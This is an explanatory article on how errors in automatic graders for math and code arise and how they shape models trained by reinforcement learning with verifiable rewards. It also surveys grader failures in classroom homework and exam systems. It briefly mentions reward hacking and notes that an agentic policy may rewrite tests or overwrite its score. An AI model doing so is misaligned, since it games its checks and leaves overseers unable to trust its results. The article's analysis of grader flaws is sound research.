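# Errors in automatic graders for math and code, and their effects on the models trained against them

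## How an automatic grader becomes a training signal

An automatic grader is a program that marks an answer right or wrong without a person reading it. Programming courses have used these programs, usually called autograders, for decades. A student uploads code, the autograder runs it on inputs the instructor chose, and the mark comes back within seconds. Online math homework uses similar programs that compare the student's typed answer with a stored one. Both kinds of grader make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer written in a notation the grader wasn't built to handle, or passing a program whose bugs the tests don't trigger. In a classroom, a student who loses a few points to a grading error can complain.

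Developers of large language models (AI systems that write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece) now use the same kind of program for training. The model attempts a problem several times, the grader marks the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the ones marked correct become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Nobody complains about a wrong mark during this process, so the algorithm uses the mark as it stands and the error affects how the model is adjusted.

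Researchers call the grading program a verifier. "Checker" is a plainer word that covers test suites, judging models and simple answer-matching scripts.

### Where the recipe came from

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Until then, reinforcement learning on language models had mostly relied on a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences to score answers. The Tülu team replaced it with a function that returned 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else. They trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems from two standard collections and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. The team acknowledged that the idea had precedents in mathematics; their contribution was making it one stage of a general training pipeline.

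Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method famous. Its most striking experiment trained a model called R1-Zero from a base model using only problems and a checker, with no human-written solutions. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, the model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek chose rule-based checkers for reasoning tasks because it had observed that neural reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good.

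By 2026 the method had spread well beyond math and code. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RLVR stage that covers math, code, terminal use, office work, software engineering, search and safety. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call reinforcement-learning environments central to how the leading labs train models. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments in the following year. An environment consists of a set of tasks and the grader that scores them, so a good deal of that money would go to graders.

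### One training step on one problem

For example, a model might be trained on this problem: what fraction of the whole numbers from 1 to 12 are divisible by 3 or 4? There are four multiples of 3 and three multiples of 4, but 12 is in both groups, so six numbers qualify and the answer is 1/2. The training set stores this answer, called the answer key, with the problem.

The model in training now produces eight rollouts, which are complete attempts at the problem, including the reasoning. Researchers call this model the policy because it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers. The rollouts differ because sampling involves chance. Suppose six count correctly and end with 1/2, while two count the number 12 twice and end with 7/12.

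A checker cannot easily find an answer in free-form reasoning, so the prompt specifies where the policy should put it. DeepSeek required the final answer to a math problem in a specified format, such as inside a box. The checker finds the box in each rollout, extracts its contents and ignores the rest. It then compares the contents with the key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The eight rollouts receive rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

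Raw rewards say little about what to change, because a reward of 1 means one thing on a problem the policy always solves and another on a problem it almost never solves. The algorithm that DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), therefore scores each rollout against the others for the same problem. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

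In the example, the mean is 6/8, or 0.75. The correct rollouts are 0.25 above it and the wrong ones are 0.75 below. The variance is (6 × 0.25² + 2 × 0.75²) / 8 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, about +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, about −1.73. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

Each wrong rollout here carries three times the weight of each correct one because there are a third as many wrong rollouts. In general, the rarer an outcome is within the group, the more weight each rollout with that outcome gets. If the checker marks a share p of the group right, a rollout marked right gets √((1−p)/p) and a rollout marked wrong gets −√(p/(1−p)). On a hard problem where one rollout in eight succeeds, the success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38.

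If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy then learns nothing from that problem in that step. This happens often enough that some training programs discard such groups and sample new ones. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), which also used eight rollouts per prompt, left resampling off in its comparison run with right-or-wrong rewards to make the stall visible. A single checker error can therefore remove the training signal from a hard problem if it rejects the only correct rollout.

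The algorithm then updates the policy. For each rollout, it divides the probability under the adjusted policy by the probability under the old policy and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the policy to make the average of these products as large as possible, so rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep each update small, the algorithm uses clipping, which removes the incentive to move the ratio past a set limit, and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek used 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems per step and trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million scored rollouts.

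GRPO calculates a completion's advantage entirely by comparing it with other completions for the same prompt. For this reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), people often run it with far more samples per prompt than older algorithms. The older algorithm that the Tülu team used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the reward and compares each rollout's reward with the prediction. Both algorithms get their rewards from the checker, so when the checker rejects a correct rollout, training makes that rollout less likely.

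The mark also applies to the whole rollout, so the reward does not separate the step that made the answer correct from the words around it, the language of the reasoning, the use of a slash instead of a decimal point, or the box around the answer. The six successful rollouts share a layout as well as correct counting, and the update makes both more likely.

### Three kinds of checker

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, sorts checkers by what they compare a response with.

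The grader in the example uses answer matching. The program extracts the final answer, cleans it up using fixed rules, and checks whether it equals the answer key. It may compare the characters, compare the numbers within some tolerance, or use an algebra program to try to show that the two expressions are equal. Much of the trouble with math checkers comes from the difficulty of deciding when two answers count as the same.

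Code needs a different kind of checker, because thousands of different programs can correctly solve the same problem. The checker compiles the submission and runs it on stored inputs from a test suite, which serves as the answer key. This method is almost unchanged from classroom autograders. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify formal mathematical proofs line by line, are the same kind of grader.

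When neither a rule nor a test can grade a response, developers use a language model as the judge. It reads the response, usually alongside a reference answer or a list of criteria, and grades it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and a judging model for the rest. DeepSeek trains the policy itself as the judge, so the same network writes answers and scores them.

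Gupta and Joshi found that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct solutions, while tests and judging models more often err by accepting incorrect ones. They found exceptions to both patterns and concluded that what a checker tests and who built it matter more than its type.

### Marks against the truth

A mark and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | Checker marks it right (reward 1) | Checker marks it wrong (reward 0) |
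|---|---|---|
| **The answer is correct** | true positive | false negative |
| **The answer is wrong** | false positive | true negative |

A false negative is a correct answer marked wrong, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. A false positive is a wrong answer marked right, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The false-negative rate is easy to confuse with the share of rejections that are mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them correct, and the checker rejects all 400 wrong ones and 60 of the correct ones. Its false-negative rate is 60 out of 600, or 10%, but 60 of its 460 rejections, or 13%, are mistakes. Published studies report both kinds of figure, and the gap between them widens as the model improves, because a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers to reject.

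Using the table requires knowing which answers are correct, and that depends on what the designer chooses to count as correct. Most of the research considers only the final answer, but Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer also wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two averages that ordinary training does not separate: the reward that the checker in use gives the policy's answers, and the reward that a faultless checker would give, which is the policy's true accuracy. Training optimizes only the first, though the two would be equal if the checker were perfect. In most real projects, nobody can compute true accuracy during training because a faultless checker is too expensive or does not exist. Egashira and colleagues therefore used long sums of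 decimal numbers, for which the exact answer is easy to compute, and deliberately added errors to the checker. They also distinguish random errors, which depend on nothing about an answer except whether it is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the problem or the answer that a policy may learn to produce or avoid.

### Where errors get in

Gupta and Joshi locate four points at which errors enter the loop, and the divisibility problem can illustrate most of them.

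The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. If whoever wrote it also counted 12 twice and stored 7/12, a correctly working checker will accept the two mistaken rollouts and reject the six correct ones, giving them +1.73 and −0.58 each, respectively. For code, a wrong key might be a test that expects the wrong output.

Extraction may fail, so that the grader never compares the policy's actual answer with the reference. A rollout that solves the problem and concludes "exactly half of them" but omits the answer box receives no reward. Other rules can extract the wrong value. For grade-school word problems, the Tülu team used the last number in the response, which is sensible but would read a solution ending "she pays $18 for the 3 tickets" as 3.

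The grader may judge an answer incorrectly. A checker that compares answers character by character rejects 0.5 when the answer key lists 1/2. A test suite that doesn't include an empty list as input accepts a program that crashes on empty lists, and a model used as a grader may approve a confident paragraph that contains no answer.

The last way errors can enter is through the policy's access to the grader. A policy that works as an agent, with a terminal and permission to edit files, can sometimes rewrite the tests or overwrite the score, which a policy that only writes out solutions to math problems cannot do. Developers now train on many agentic tasks of this kind, so this is no longer a remote possibility.

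### Form and correctness

Suppose all eight rollouts solve the divisibility problem, but five write the answer as 1/2 and three write it as 0.5. A sound checker gives all eight the same reward, so this group doesn't change the policy. A checker that matches characters gives the five fractions a reward of 1 and the three decimals a reward of 0. The resulting advantages are about +0.77 for the fraction and −1.29 for the decimal, which train the policy only to prefer one notation over the other.

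A checker's accepted form is the notation it recognises, and format conformity is the drift of the policy's outputs towards that form. This drift may be harmless in itself, since writing 1/2 in a box is no worse than writing 0.5 in a sentence. Developers sometimes reward form deliberately. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero a separate reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for enclosing its reasoning in the prescribed markers. But rewarding form can reduce performance. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in a single language, the model performed slightly worse in the company's own comparison, a loss DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning more readable.

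DeepSeek made its trade-off knowingly, but a developer whose checker rejects correct answers without anyone noticing has made no such choice. The central question about these errors is whether learning the accepted form leaves the model solving fewer problems correctly than it otherwise would. The policy might pick up the form early and then go on learning mathematics as before. It might also lose sound ways of solving problems because they tended to come in the wrong notation, or spend much of a limited training run on layout. The training score rises both when wrong answers become correct and when already correct answers move into the accepted form, so distinguishing these cases requires a second grader that recognises correct answers however the model writes them.

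## When two answers count as the same answer

To recognise a correct answer however the model writes it, a grader needs a rule for when two expressions are the same answer. Several sensible rules exist, and they disagree about ordinary cases. Developers can't count a grader's errors until they pick a rule, because a rejection that is correct under one rule may be a mistake under another.

### Four relations

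The strictest rule accepts an answer only if it matches the answer key character for character. It is trivial to program, but it rejects 0.5 when the key is 1/2.

Under a looser rule, the checker computes both values and accepts the answer if they differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, 0.5 matches 1/2 and 12/36 matches 1/3, but 0.33 and 0.34 also match 1/3. Scaling the tolerance to the size of the key can still let wrong answers through. A checker that allows an error of one part in 10,000 will accept 1,000,000 for a counting problem whose answer is 1,000,003.

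A third rule requires the two answers to be the same mathematical object. Two numbers must be exactly equal, and two formulas must agree for every value of their variables. This rule accepts 12/36 for 1/3 and rejects 0.33. But if the task is to expand (x+1)², it also accepts (x+1)² unchanged, because the expression and its expansion are the same object. The fourth rule therefore also requires the answer to be in the form the task specifies.

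| Task and key | Answer | Same string | Same number within 0.01 | Same object | Same object in the form asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a probability: 1/2 | 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Find a probability: 1/3 | 12/36 | no | yes | yes | yes, unless the task asked for lowest terms |
| Find a probability: 1/3 | 0.33 | no | yes | no | no |
| Expand (x+1)²: x²+2x+1 | (x+1)² | no | yes, at every x | yes | no |
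| Expand (x+1)²: x²+2x+1 | x²+x+x+1 | no | yes, at every x | yes | arguable |

Some tasks have many right answers that are not equal to each other. An antiderivative of x² is any function whose derivative is x², so x³/3 and x³/3 + 1 both qualify, although they are never equal. Similarly, if (1, 2, 3) is an eigenvector of a matrix (a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks), then so is (17, 34, 51). The answer key for such a task gives only one of the right answers, so a checker does better to test the defining property, for instance by differentiating the student's function.

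A correct answer outside the requested box is a different kind of problem, because all four rules compare two expressions and here the checker has only one.

### Mathematically right and pedagogically right

The arguable row in the table comes from work on university homework systems. *A Comparison of Equality in Computer Algebra and Correctness in Mathematical Pedagogy* (Bradford, Davenport and Sangwin, 2009) splits the instruction "expand" into an explicit task, multiplying out the brackets, and an implicit one, tidying up the result. The answer x²+x+x+1 completes only the first. It is mathematically right because it equals the expression in the question, but a teacher may not accept it as pedagogically right because the student hasn't combined the two x terms. In the answer 2x+x²+1, the student has done all the work and only the order of the terms is unusual.

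They proposed to make this distinction precise by asking "under which congruence is the pupil's answer equal to the teacher's?" A congruence is a notion of equality defined by a list of rules, such as a+b = b+a. Two expressions are equal under it if the rules, applied to whole expressions or to parts of them, can turn one into the other. Adding rules makes more expressions equal, so a teacher can control how strict "same" is by choosing the rules.

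Bradford and colleagues sort the rules for turning a pupil's answer into the teacher's into three classes. Underlying rules, such as reordering a sum, make no difference that matters to a teacher. Venial rules cover tidying that the pupil should have done. Fatal rules are what the question is meant to test, so a pupil who leaves them for the grader to apply hasn't answered it. The program finds the least it must apply to get from the pupil's answer to the teacher's, and sets the mark accordingly. In their main example, the task is to differentiate sin² 2x, and the teacher's answer is 4 sin 2x cos 2x.

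| Pupil's answer | What the program must apply to reach the key | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sin 2x cos 2x | nothing | 1 |
| 2 × 2 sin 2x cos 2x | a venial rule (multiply the numbers) | 0.8 |
| 2 sin 2x cos 2x + 2 sin 2x cos 2x | a venial rule (collect like terms) | 0.8 |
| "the derivative of sin² 2x" | fatal rules (differentiate) | 0 |
| 2 sin 4x | no combination of the listed rules works | 0 |

The mark in the last row is a false negative. The answer 2 sin 4x is correct, but the list didn't include the identity sin x cos x = ½ sin 2x. Adding the identity corrects the mark, but its effect on the original key depends on how the identity is classed. If it is an underlying rule, both ways of writing the derivative get full marks. If it is venial, 2 sin 4x becomes the model answer and the original key drops to 0.8, as Bradford and colleagues point out in their slides on the work.

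The same expression can deserve different marks at different stages of teaching. Davenport (2014), in *Formal Statements of Pedagogic Correctness*, gives the example of a pupil who writes y+x+y for x+2y. The answer is wrong while the class is learning to collect terms, earns 8 out of 10 in the next course, and is right wherever collecting terms is beside the point. Davenport also notes that nobody had yet built or tested the three-class scheme. It is useful for judging checkers mainly as a concept, because it makes what counts as the same answer depend on a list of rules that somebody has to write down.

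### Separate tests for equivalence and form

STACK, a working system that Sangwin began developing at the University of Birmingham in 2004, splits the decision in a similar way. Students type in a formula, and the computer algebra program Maxima examines it. In *Who uses STACK?*, Sangwin (2015) describes the typical question as checking both that the answer is algebraically equivalent to the correct one and that it is in the appropriate form, such as factored.

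The question's author chooses which tests to use. STACK's *Equivalence answer tests*, a page of the system's documentation, lists one group of them roughly from strict to loose. The strictest test requires the two expressions to have the same structure, symbol for symbol. The next lets the student reorder and regroup sums and products but do no arithmetic, so 2x+y matches y+2x, but x+x+y does not match 2x+y. The most commonly used test subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies, and accepts the answer if the result is zero. A looser one lets the student rename the variables, which helps when the task is to set up an equation and the student may call the unknown width x or w.

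Separate tests check the form of an answer, and some of them don't use the answer key. The test for lowest terms checks only how the student wrote the numbers. STACK's *LowestTerms* records that 2/4 fails, while 0.5 and 0.33 both pass. A question author who used this test alone would accept 0.33 whatever the right answer was. The test for factored form also checks equivalence, according to STACK's *Algebraic Form*, but it requires a definition of "factored". Bradford and colleagues found at least five meanings for the polynomial x⁸+16x⁴+48 in a 2010 paper with the same title as their 2009 one. The factorisation (x⁴+4)(x⁴+12) satisfies the weakest of them. Over the integers, the first factor splits again into (x²+2x+2)(x²−2x+2), and the polynomial can be factored further over the real or complex numbers. STACK requires factors that don't split over the rational numbers.

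Integration gave the developers more trouble. Their original test tries to judge the antiderivative and its constant together, and STACK's *Int* lists its results for dozens of answers. For the integral of x², the test accepts x³/3 + c and rejects x³/3 + 1, unless the question author switches on an option to forgive the missing arbitrary constant. Rejecting x³/3 + 1 is defensible if the task asked for the general solution, but other rejections are clear false negatives. When the key is log|x−3| + log|x+3|, the test accepts log|(x−3)(x+3)| + c but rejects log|x²−9| + c, the same function with the brackets multiplied out. It also rejects ½ ln|x+3| + c when the key is ½ ln|2x+6| + c, although the two differ only by the constant ½ ln 2. Another option makes the test accept this answer, but the question author has to foresee the need for it.

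According to STACK's *Calculus answer tests*, the developers later addressed this by splitting the test in two. One part differentiates the student's answer and compares derivatives, and the other checks for an added constant. By default, the second part still requires "+c" and rejects "+c³", although the documentation acknowledges that c³ is mathematically just as good because it can also take any real value.

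WeBWorK, another homework system, has a setting with the opposite effect. It accepts sin x and sin x + 5 as an antiderivative of cos x but rejects sin x + C, because the last is a family of functions and the task is to give one function. Both systems are correct because they grade different tasks, but a student who sees only the word "integrate" can't tell which task is meant.

### Where algebra gives out

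No program can decide equivalence for all expressions. Two functions f and g are the same if f − g is zero everywhere, and Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no program can always determine whether it is. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia, this holds even for expressions built only from the rational numbers, π, ln 2, a variable x, addition, multiplication, putting one function inside another, and the sine, exponential and absolute value functions.

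The proof uses formulas with sines to encode equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, which works because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. For each such equation, one can build a function A that is negative somewhere exactly when the equation has a solution. The function |A| − A is then zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always tell whether a function is zero everywhere could therefore decide which of these equations have solutions, and mathematicians had already shown that no program can do that for all equations of the relevant kind. Laczkovich, in *Elementary functions*, draws the same conclusion for the elementary functions of a calculus course, provided that arcsine counts as one of them.

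Bradford and colleagues report that the undecidable cases do not come up in practice and that a grader can mostly exclude them by restricting what students may type. For polynomials, a program can simply multiply everything out and compare coefficients. Ordinary failures come from limits in the software. STACK cannot show that ∛(√108+10) − ∛(√108−10) equals 2, an example from the sixteenth-century algebraist Cardano, because Maxima's simplifier isn't strong enough. Large powers can also make the calculation run out of time, and the settings that prevent this make the test weaker.

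A checker needs a fallback for comparisons it can't complete, and the choice of fallback affects which errors it makes. Marking the answer wrong produces false negatives, mostly on unusual notation. A more lenient fallback is to evaluate both answers at a handful of random points, as WeBWorK does for all its formulas. Bradford and colleagues call this technique "unreasonably effective" for calculus, but it can produce false positives. A checker that happened to try only positive values would accept |x| for x. A third option is to send the answer to a person. STACK's *Answer tests* allows for this, since each test returns true, false or "fail", where "fail" means that the test itself broke down. If the reward must be 1 or 0, a comparison that crashes or times out has to be scored as one or the other unless the developer discards the rollout.

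### Required forms and irrelevant ones

A checker that rejects an answer for its form is enforcing a requirement only if the task stated that form and the form matters to what the task is meant to test. Otherwise, rejecting a correct answer for its form is a false negative. Rejecting (x+1)² as the answer to "expand (x+1)²" is sound because expansion is both stated and relevant. Rejecting a correct probability because it is written as 0.5 or 12/36 is an error if the task didn't specify a form. Rejecting x²+x+x+1 is also an error if the instruction was only "expand", though a teacher could fairly reply that everyone in the class knew to collect terms. A model drawing on text from thousands of classrooms can't rely on one class's convention, so the task has to state it. WeBWorK's *Expanded Polynomial*, a sample problem for question authors, does this by asking for the expanded form ax²+bx+c,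 and its checker requires fully simplified coefficients.

Telling people what form an answer should take helps only if the instruction specifies a single form, and "simplify" often doesn't. Bradford and colleagues found a 1904 algebra textbook that used the word both for multiplying out brackets and for factoring and cancelling. Teachers from the French preparatory classes admitted to Davenport that in their exercises it meant "give me what I expect".

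Construct-irrelevant variance, a term the psychologist Samuel Messick made standard in educational testing, is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability, or construct, that a test is supposed to measure. For example, a word problem in difficult English measures reading as well as arithmetic. A checker that matches characters can give different scores to two models that are equally good at mathematics if one usually writes fractions and the other decimals. When all the rollouts in a training group are correct and differ only in notation, all of the variance in reward is construct-irrelevant.

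The requirement to box the answer is the hardest case for this rule, because the prompt states it. One objection is that following format instructions is a skill in its own right. A program that reads the box can't use an answer written anywhere else, so a model that omits the box is less useful. Sangwin similarly holds that undergraduates in mathematics, science and engineering should learn to type simple expressions accurately in a fairly strict syntax. The objection is right for some tasks. When the Tülu team trained on instructions with testable constraints, obeying the constraints was the skill being measured.

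For a math problem, it is better to give one mark for the mathematics and another for the layout. With a single mark, a model that solves the problem but leaves out the box gets the same 0 as one that can't solve it. The developer can still add the two marks into one reward, as DeepSeek did with its reward for reasoning markers, choosing how much a missing box lowers the total. When the box is missing, though, the checker can award the mark for the mathematics only if it can find the answer elsewhere in the response. That requires a looser extraction rule, which will sometimes pick up an intermediate result instead.

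## Grading failures that recur in education

People who build automatic graders for students constantly have to balance the risk of rejecting correct work against the risk of accepting wrong work. Their experience is well documented because a teacher can re-mark a batch of answers by hand to find the program's mistakes.

### A grader that weighs words

*Attitudes Surrounding an Imperfect AI Autograder* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a grader that the University of Illinois used in an introductory programming course with about 600 students. Students read a short piece of code and explained in English what it did. For each question, the developers fitted a logistic regression model to answers that people had marked the semester before. The model gives each word and each pair of adjacent words a positive or negative weight. It adds up the weights for a new answer, converts the total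 into a probability that the answer is correct, and gives credit if the probability is above a cutoff.

The grader rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted 15% of wrong ones. It could misgrade "returns whether x is odd or even" because the answer contains both "odd" and "even", which count as conflicting evidence. It could also reject an answer that used "largest variable" where most students had written "largest number", because that wording was rare in its training data. It could accept a wrong answer because an early "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving most of its word pairs intact, and because a false statement doesn't lower the score if none of its words has a negative weight.

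Hsu and colleagues also report that 24% of the answers the grader accepted were wrong, while 6% of those it rejected were correct. These figures imply that only about a third of the answers were correct, so the grader had many more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. Even so, it made about as many mistakes as a teaching assistant with average experience.

### Correct work marked wrong

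Some correct answers are marked wrong because the program misreads them before comparing them with the expected answer. Sangwin, in *Providing Feedback to Students’ Assignments* (2003), examined what first-year students at Birmingham typed into AIM, a homework system built on the computer algebra program Maple. One student, integrating x^(5/4), typed 4/9\*x^9/4. The student almost certainly meant (4/9)x^(9/4), which is correct, but the program applies powers before division, so it read the answer as x⁹/9. Sangwin counted 16 such answers in the first attempts of 190 students.

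Automatic graders can also misread handwriting. Grabowski (2026), in *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading*, studied exams on which students write each answer as a single capital letter in a printed table. The test set had 61 exams and 3,141 answers. An older image-recognition program rejected 183 correct answers but accepted only 2 wrong ones, because a misread letter rarely matches the key. It missed cursive letters and letters outside their cell, and it read F as E when the bottom of the F touched the cell border. A letter written above its column could shift every later answer in the row by one place. Among general-purpose AI models given the same pages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejected 52 correct answers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rejected 144 and xAI's Grok-4.3 rejected 239.

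In *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini graded images of full exam pages from 296 students at ETH Zurich, using an image of the marking scheme for each page. It gave fewer points than the teaching assistants on 24% of the 13,616 answers and more on 14%. Drawings caused many of the obvious errors. In one case, the model counted the vertical axis of an energy diagram as an electron, decided that the student had drawn the wrong number of electrons, and gave no points for a correct sketch. It also misread which column of a true-or-false table a student had marked with a cross.

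A grader can parse an answer correctly and still fail to recognise it as equivalent to the key. STACK's rejection of log|x²−9| + c is one example, and the "odd or even" answer at Illinois is a similar case in English. AIM avoided some of these errors by testing an answer's properties. If a question asked for a quadratic with roots p and q, AIM could accept any nonzero multiple of (x−p)(x−q), expanded or not.

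Better equivalence rules don't help when nobody foresaw the answer. *Automated Grading of Anatomical Objective Structured Practical Exams Using Decision Trees* (Bernard, Sonnadara and colleagues, 2021) describes a grader for a 54-question anatomy exam, built from 368 students' submissions. For each question, the program learned a sequence of yes-or-no checks for particular words. It agreed with the expert markers 94.49% of the time on average, but it could reject a correct answer that shared no words with other correct answers. Accuracy tended to be lower on questions whose answers used a wider vocabulary (a correlation of about −0.7).

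Bernard and colleagues suggest only one remedy for these unique answers, which is a more complete key. The department's human markers already have a way to produce one. In what they call a "marking bee", they read doubtful answers aloud, argue about them, vote, and add the accepted ones to the key as they go.

### Test suites that are too weak or too strict

A programming instructor's tests can miss bugs or require behaviour that the assignment didn't specify. Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, measured both problems on four assignments from an introductory course. The instructors had refined their tests over several years and assumed the tests were thorough. Students also had to submit their own tests, so the researchers could add these to the instructor's suite and see what else they caught.

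A student's tests may be wrong, so Wrenn and colleagues first kept only the student suites that the instructor's own solution passed. On an assignment called MapReduce, the share of programs marked faulty rose from 28% to 89%. Many of the new failures came from what they call over-zealous tests, which go beyond the assignment. For example, an assignment might ask students to build a binary search tree, with smaller numbers to the left and larger ones to the right, but not mention equal numbers. A student who puts them on the left may write a test that requires this. If the instructor's solution also puts them on the left, the test passes the screening and then fails every program that puts them on the right. A test can also be over-zealous in its input, for example by giving an empty list to a function that the assignment defines only for non-empty ones.

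To screen out tests that reject correct solutions, the researchers wrote several correct solutions that deliberately differed wherever the assignment left a choice. They kept only the student test suites that all of these solutions passed.

| Assignment | Marked faulty by instructor's tests alone | With student suites screened by one solution | With student suites screened by several solutions | Students who caught a faulty program the instructor's tests had passed |
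|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocDiff | 34% | 98% | 46% | 63% |
| Nile | 35% | 97% | 35% | 0% |
| Filesystem | 22% | 52% | 26% | 9% |
| MapReduce | 28% | 89% | 57% | 29% |

If the stricter screening gives the right verdicts, the instructor's tests accepted about half of the faulty MapReduce programs and a quarter of the faulty DocDiff programs. The loosely screened tests rejected about three quarters of the correct MapReduce programs. The unchanged 35% for Nile is only weak evidence that its tests were thorough, because no student suite for Nile passed the stricter screening.

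### Wrong work marked right

Graders that learn from words often accept a wrong answer because it resembles a right one. One question on the anatomy exam asked what the heart's papillary muscles do. These muscles stop the valves between the chambers from giving way under pressure, but they don't close the valves. Bernard and colleagues' program accepted the wrong answer "contract av valves closed", probably because the experts had accepted "keep av valves closed" and the two answers share three of their four words.

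Neural networks have the same weakness. Filighera, Ochs and colleagues (2022) inserted adjectives and adverbs into incorrect student answers and got the language models BERT and T5 to mark them as correct. The models' accuracy fell by 10 to 22 percentage points. In the chemistry exam, o4-mini gave full marks for 2 Na⁺ + H₂⁻ → 2 NaH, which looks like the correct equation but has unbalanced charges.

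A grader that measures similarity also needs a cutoff for how much difference to accept. Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, trained such a grader on about 10 million answers from an online classroom tool. The network turns the answer key and the student's answer, each together with the question, into vectors, and accepts the answer if the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The best version was right 86.5% of the time. It accepted 7/80 when the key was 7/40, which is twice as large, because it compares the answers as text. It also rejected "unistall" for "uninstall", a typo the teacher had accepted. Changing the cutoff to fix one of these errors would tend to make the other more common.

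A grader that checks only the final answer can't detect a wrong method that gives the right answer. In Sangwin's study, students wrote down a quadratic with two given roots, then were asked to find its gradient halfway between them. The answer is always 0, because the curve turns there. Most students differentiated, but 6% explained that "x = 2 is a vertical line so its gradient was zero". A vertical line has no defined gradient, so these students earned the mark through a misconception. Sangwin considers this perhaps the most worrying case, since the system rewards the misunderstanding and the student has no reason to revisit it.

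The most extreme false positives come from text made to score well. *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) tested two graders on 25,000 worthless answers to ten school exam questions, generated by methods that ranged from random letters to shuffled versions of real answers. A grader that relied on short sequences of letters and words gave zero to about 77% of the fakes, while a neural network gave zero to only 53%.

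On one chemistry question, the first grader gave credit to more than 90% of the random strings. The string in the paper's title got full marks because it contains the letter pairs "ns", "nv" and "kg". The grader had learned to associate these pairs with correct answers, probably because they occur in "constant", "investigation" and the abbreviation for kilogram. The grader reads letter pairs so that it can recognise misspelled words.

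Automatic essay graders are similarly easy to fool. Singla and Shah (2020) found that altering as much as a quarter of an essay with unrelated material did not lower scores, and on average raised them. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that few students would type random letters in an exam, so these experiments measure how little the graders check rather than how often students cheat.

### When the key is wrong

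An error in the answer key can make a grader both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Schneider and colleagues found keys with typos, including one where the teacher had typed "treue", the German word for loyalty, instead of "true".

When a grader learns from marked answers, the human marks serve as the key, and they also contain errors. Schneider and colleagues looked through 300 answers and found two that the teacher had marked wrong even though they matched the teacher's own solution exactly. In the chemistry exam, a teaching assistant gave full credit for ²⁰³Ti, an isotope of titanium, when the right answer was the thallium isotope ²⁰³Tl. The model correctly gave no points, but the comparison counted this as the model's error. Published error rates for graders therefore include some mistakes made by human graders.

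### Trading one error for the other

Many of these graders compute a score and compare it with a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff lets through more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The Illinois instructor thought that rejecting correct work harmed the course more than accepting wrong work, and tuned the grader to reject less correct work, so its false-positive rate is higher than its false-negative rate.

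Extra attempts have a similar effect. If errors were independent across attempts, allowing three would cut the Illinois false-negative rate from 10% to 0.1% and raise the false-positive rate from 15% to 39%. In earlier exams, the staff had seen a large increase in false positives but only a small decrease in false negatives, so they went back to a single attempt. The small decrease suggests that many of the false negatives were systematic, since a student who keeps using wording the grader doesn't recognise will fail every time.

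A grader's errors also depend on the information it is given. Grabowski ran each model twice, once with only the exam page and once with the expected letters added as a hint. The hint makes a model more likely to read ambiguous handwriting as the correct letter, whether or not the student wrote it. With the hint, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false negatives fell from 52 to 14 and its false positives rose from 1 to 11, so its total errors fell from 53 to 25. Grok-4.3's false negatives fell from 239 to 39, but its false positives rose from 1 to 193, so its total was almost unchanged. Grabowski recommends using Gemini with the hint, arguing that taking away earned points is worse than awarding unearned ones.

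Defences against nonsense answers can make grading of genuine answers less accurate. When Ding and colleagues removed letter sequences and single words from the first grader's inputs, it rejected most of the random strings but became worse at grading real answers. A separate filter that rejected answers made up mostly of non-words also discarded 3.6% of genuine ones.

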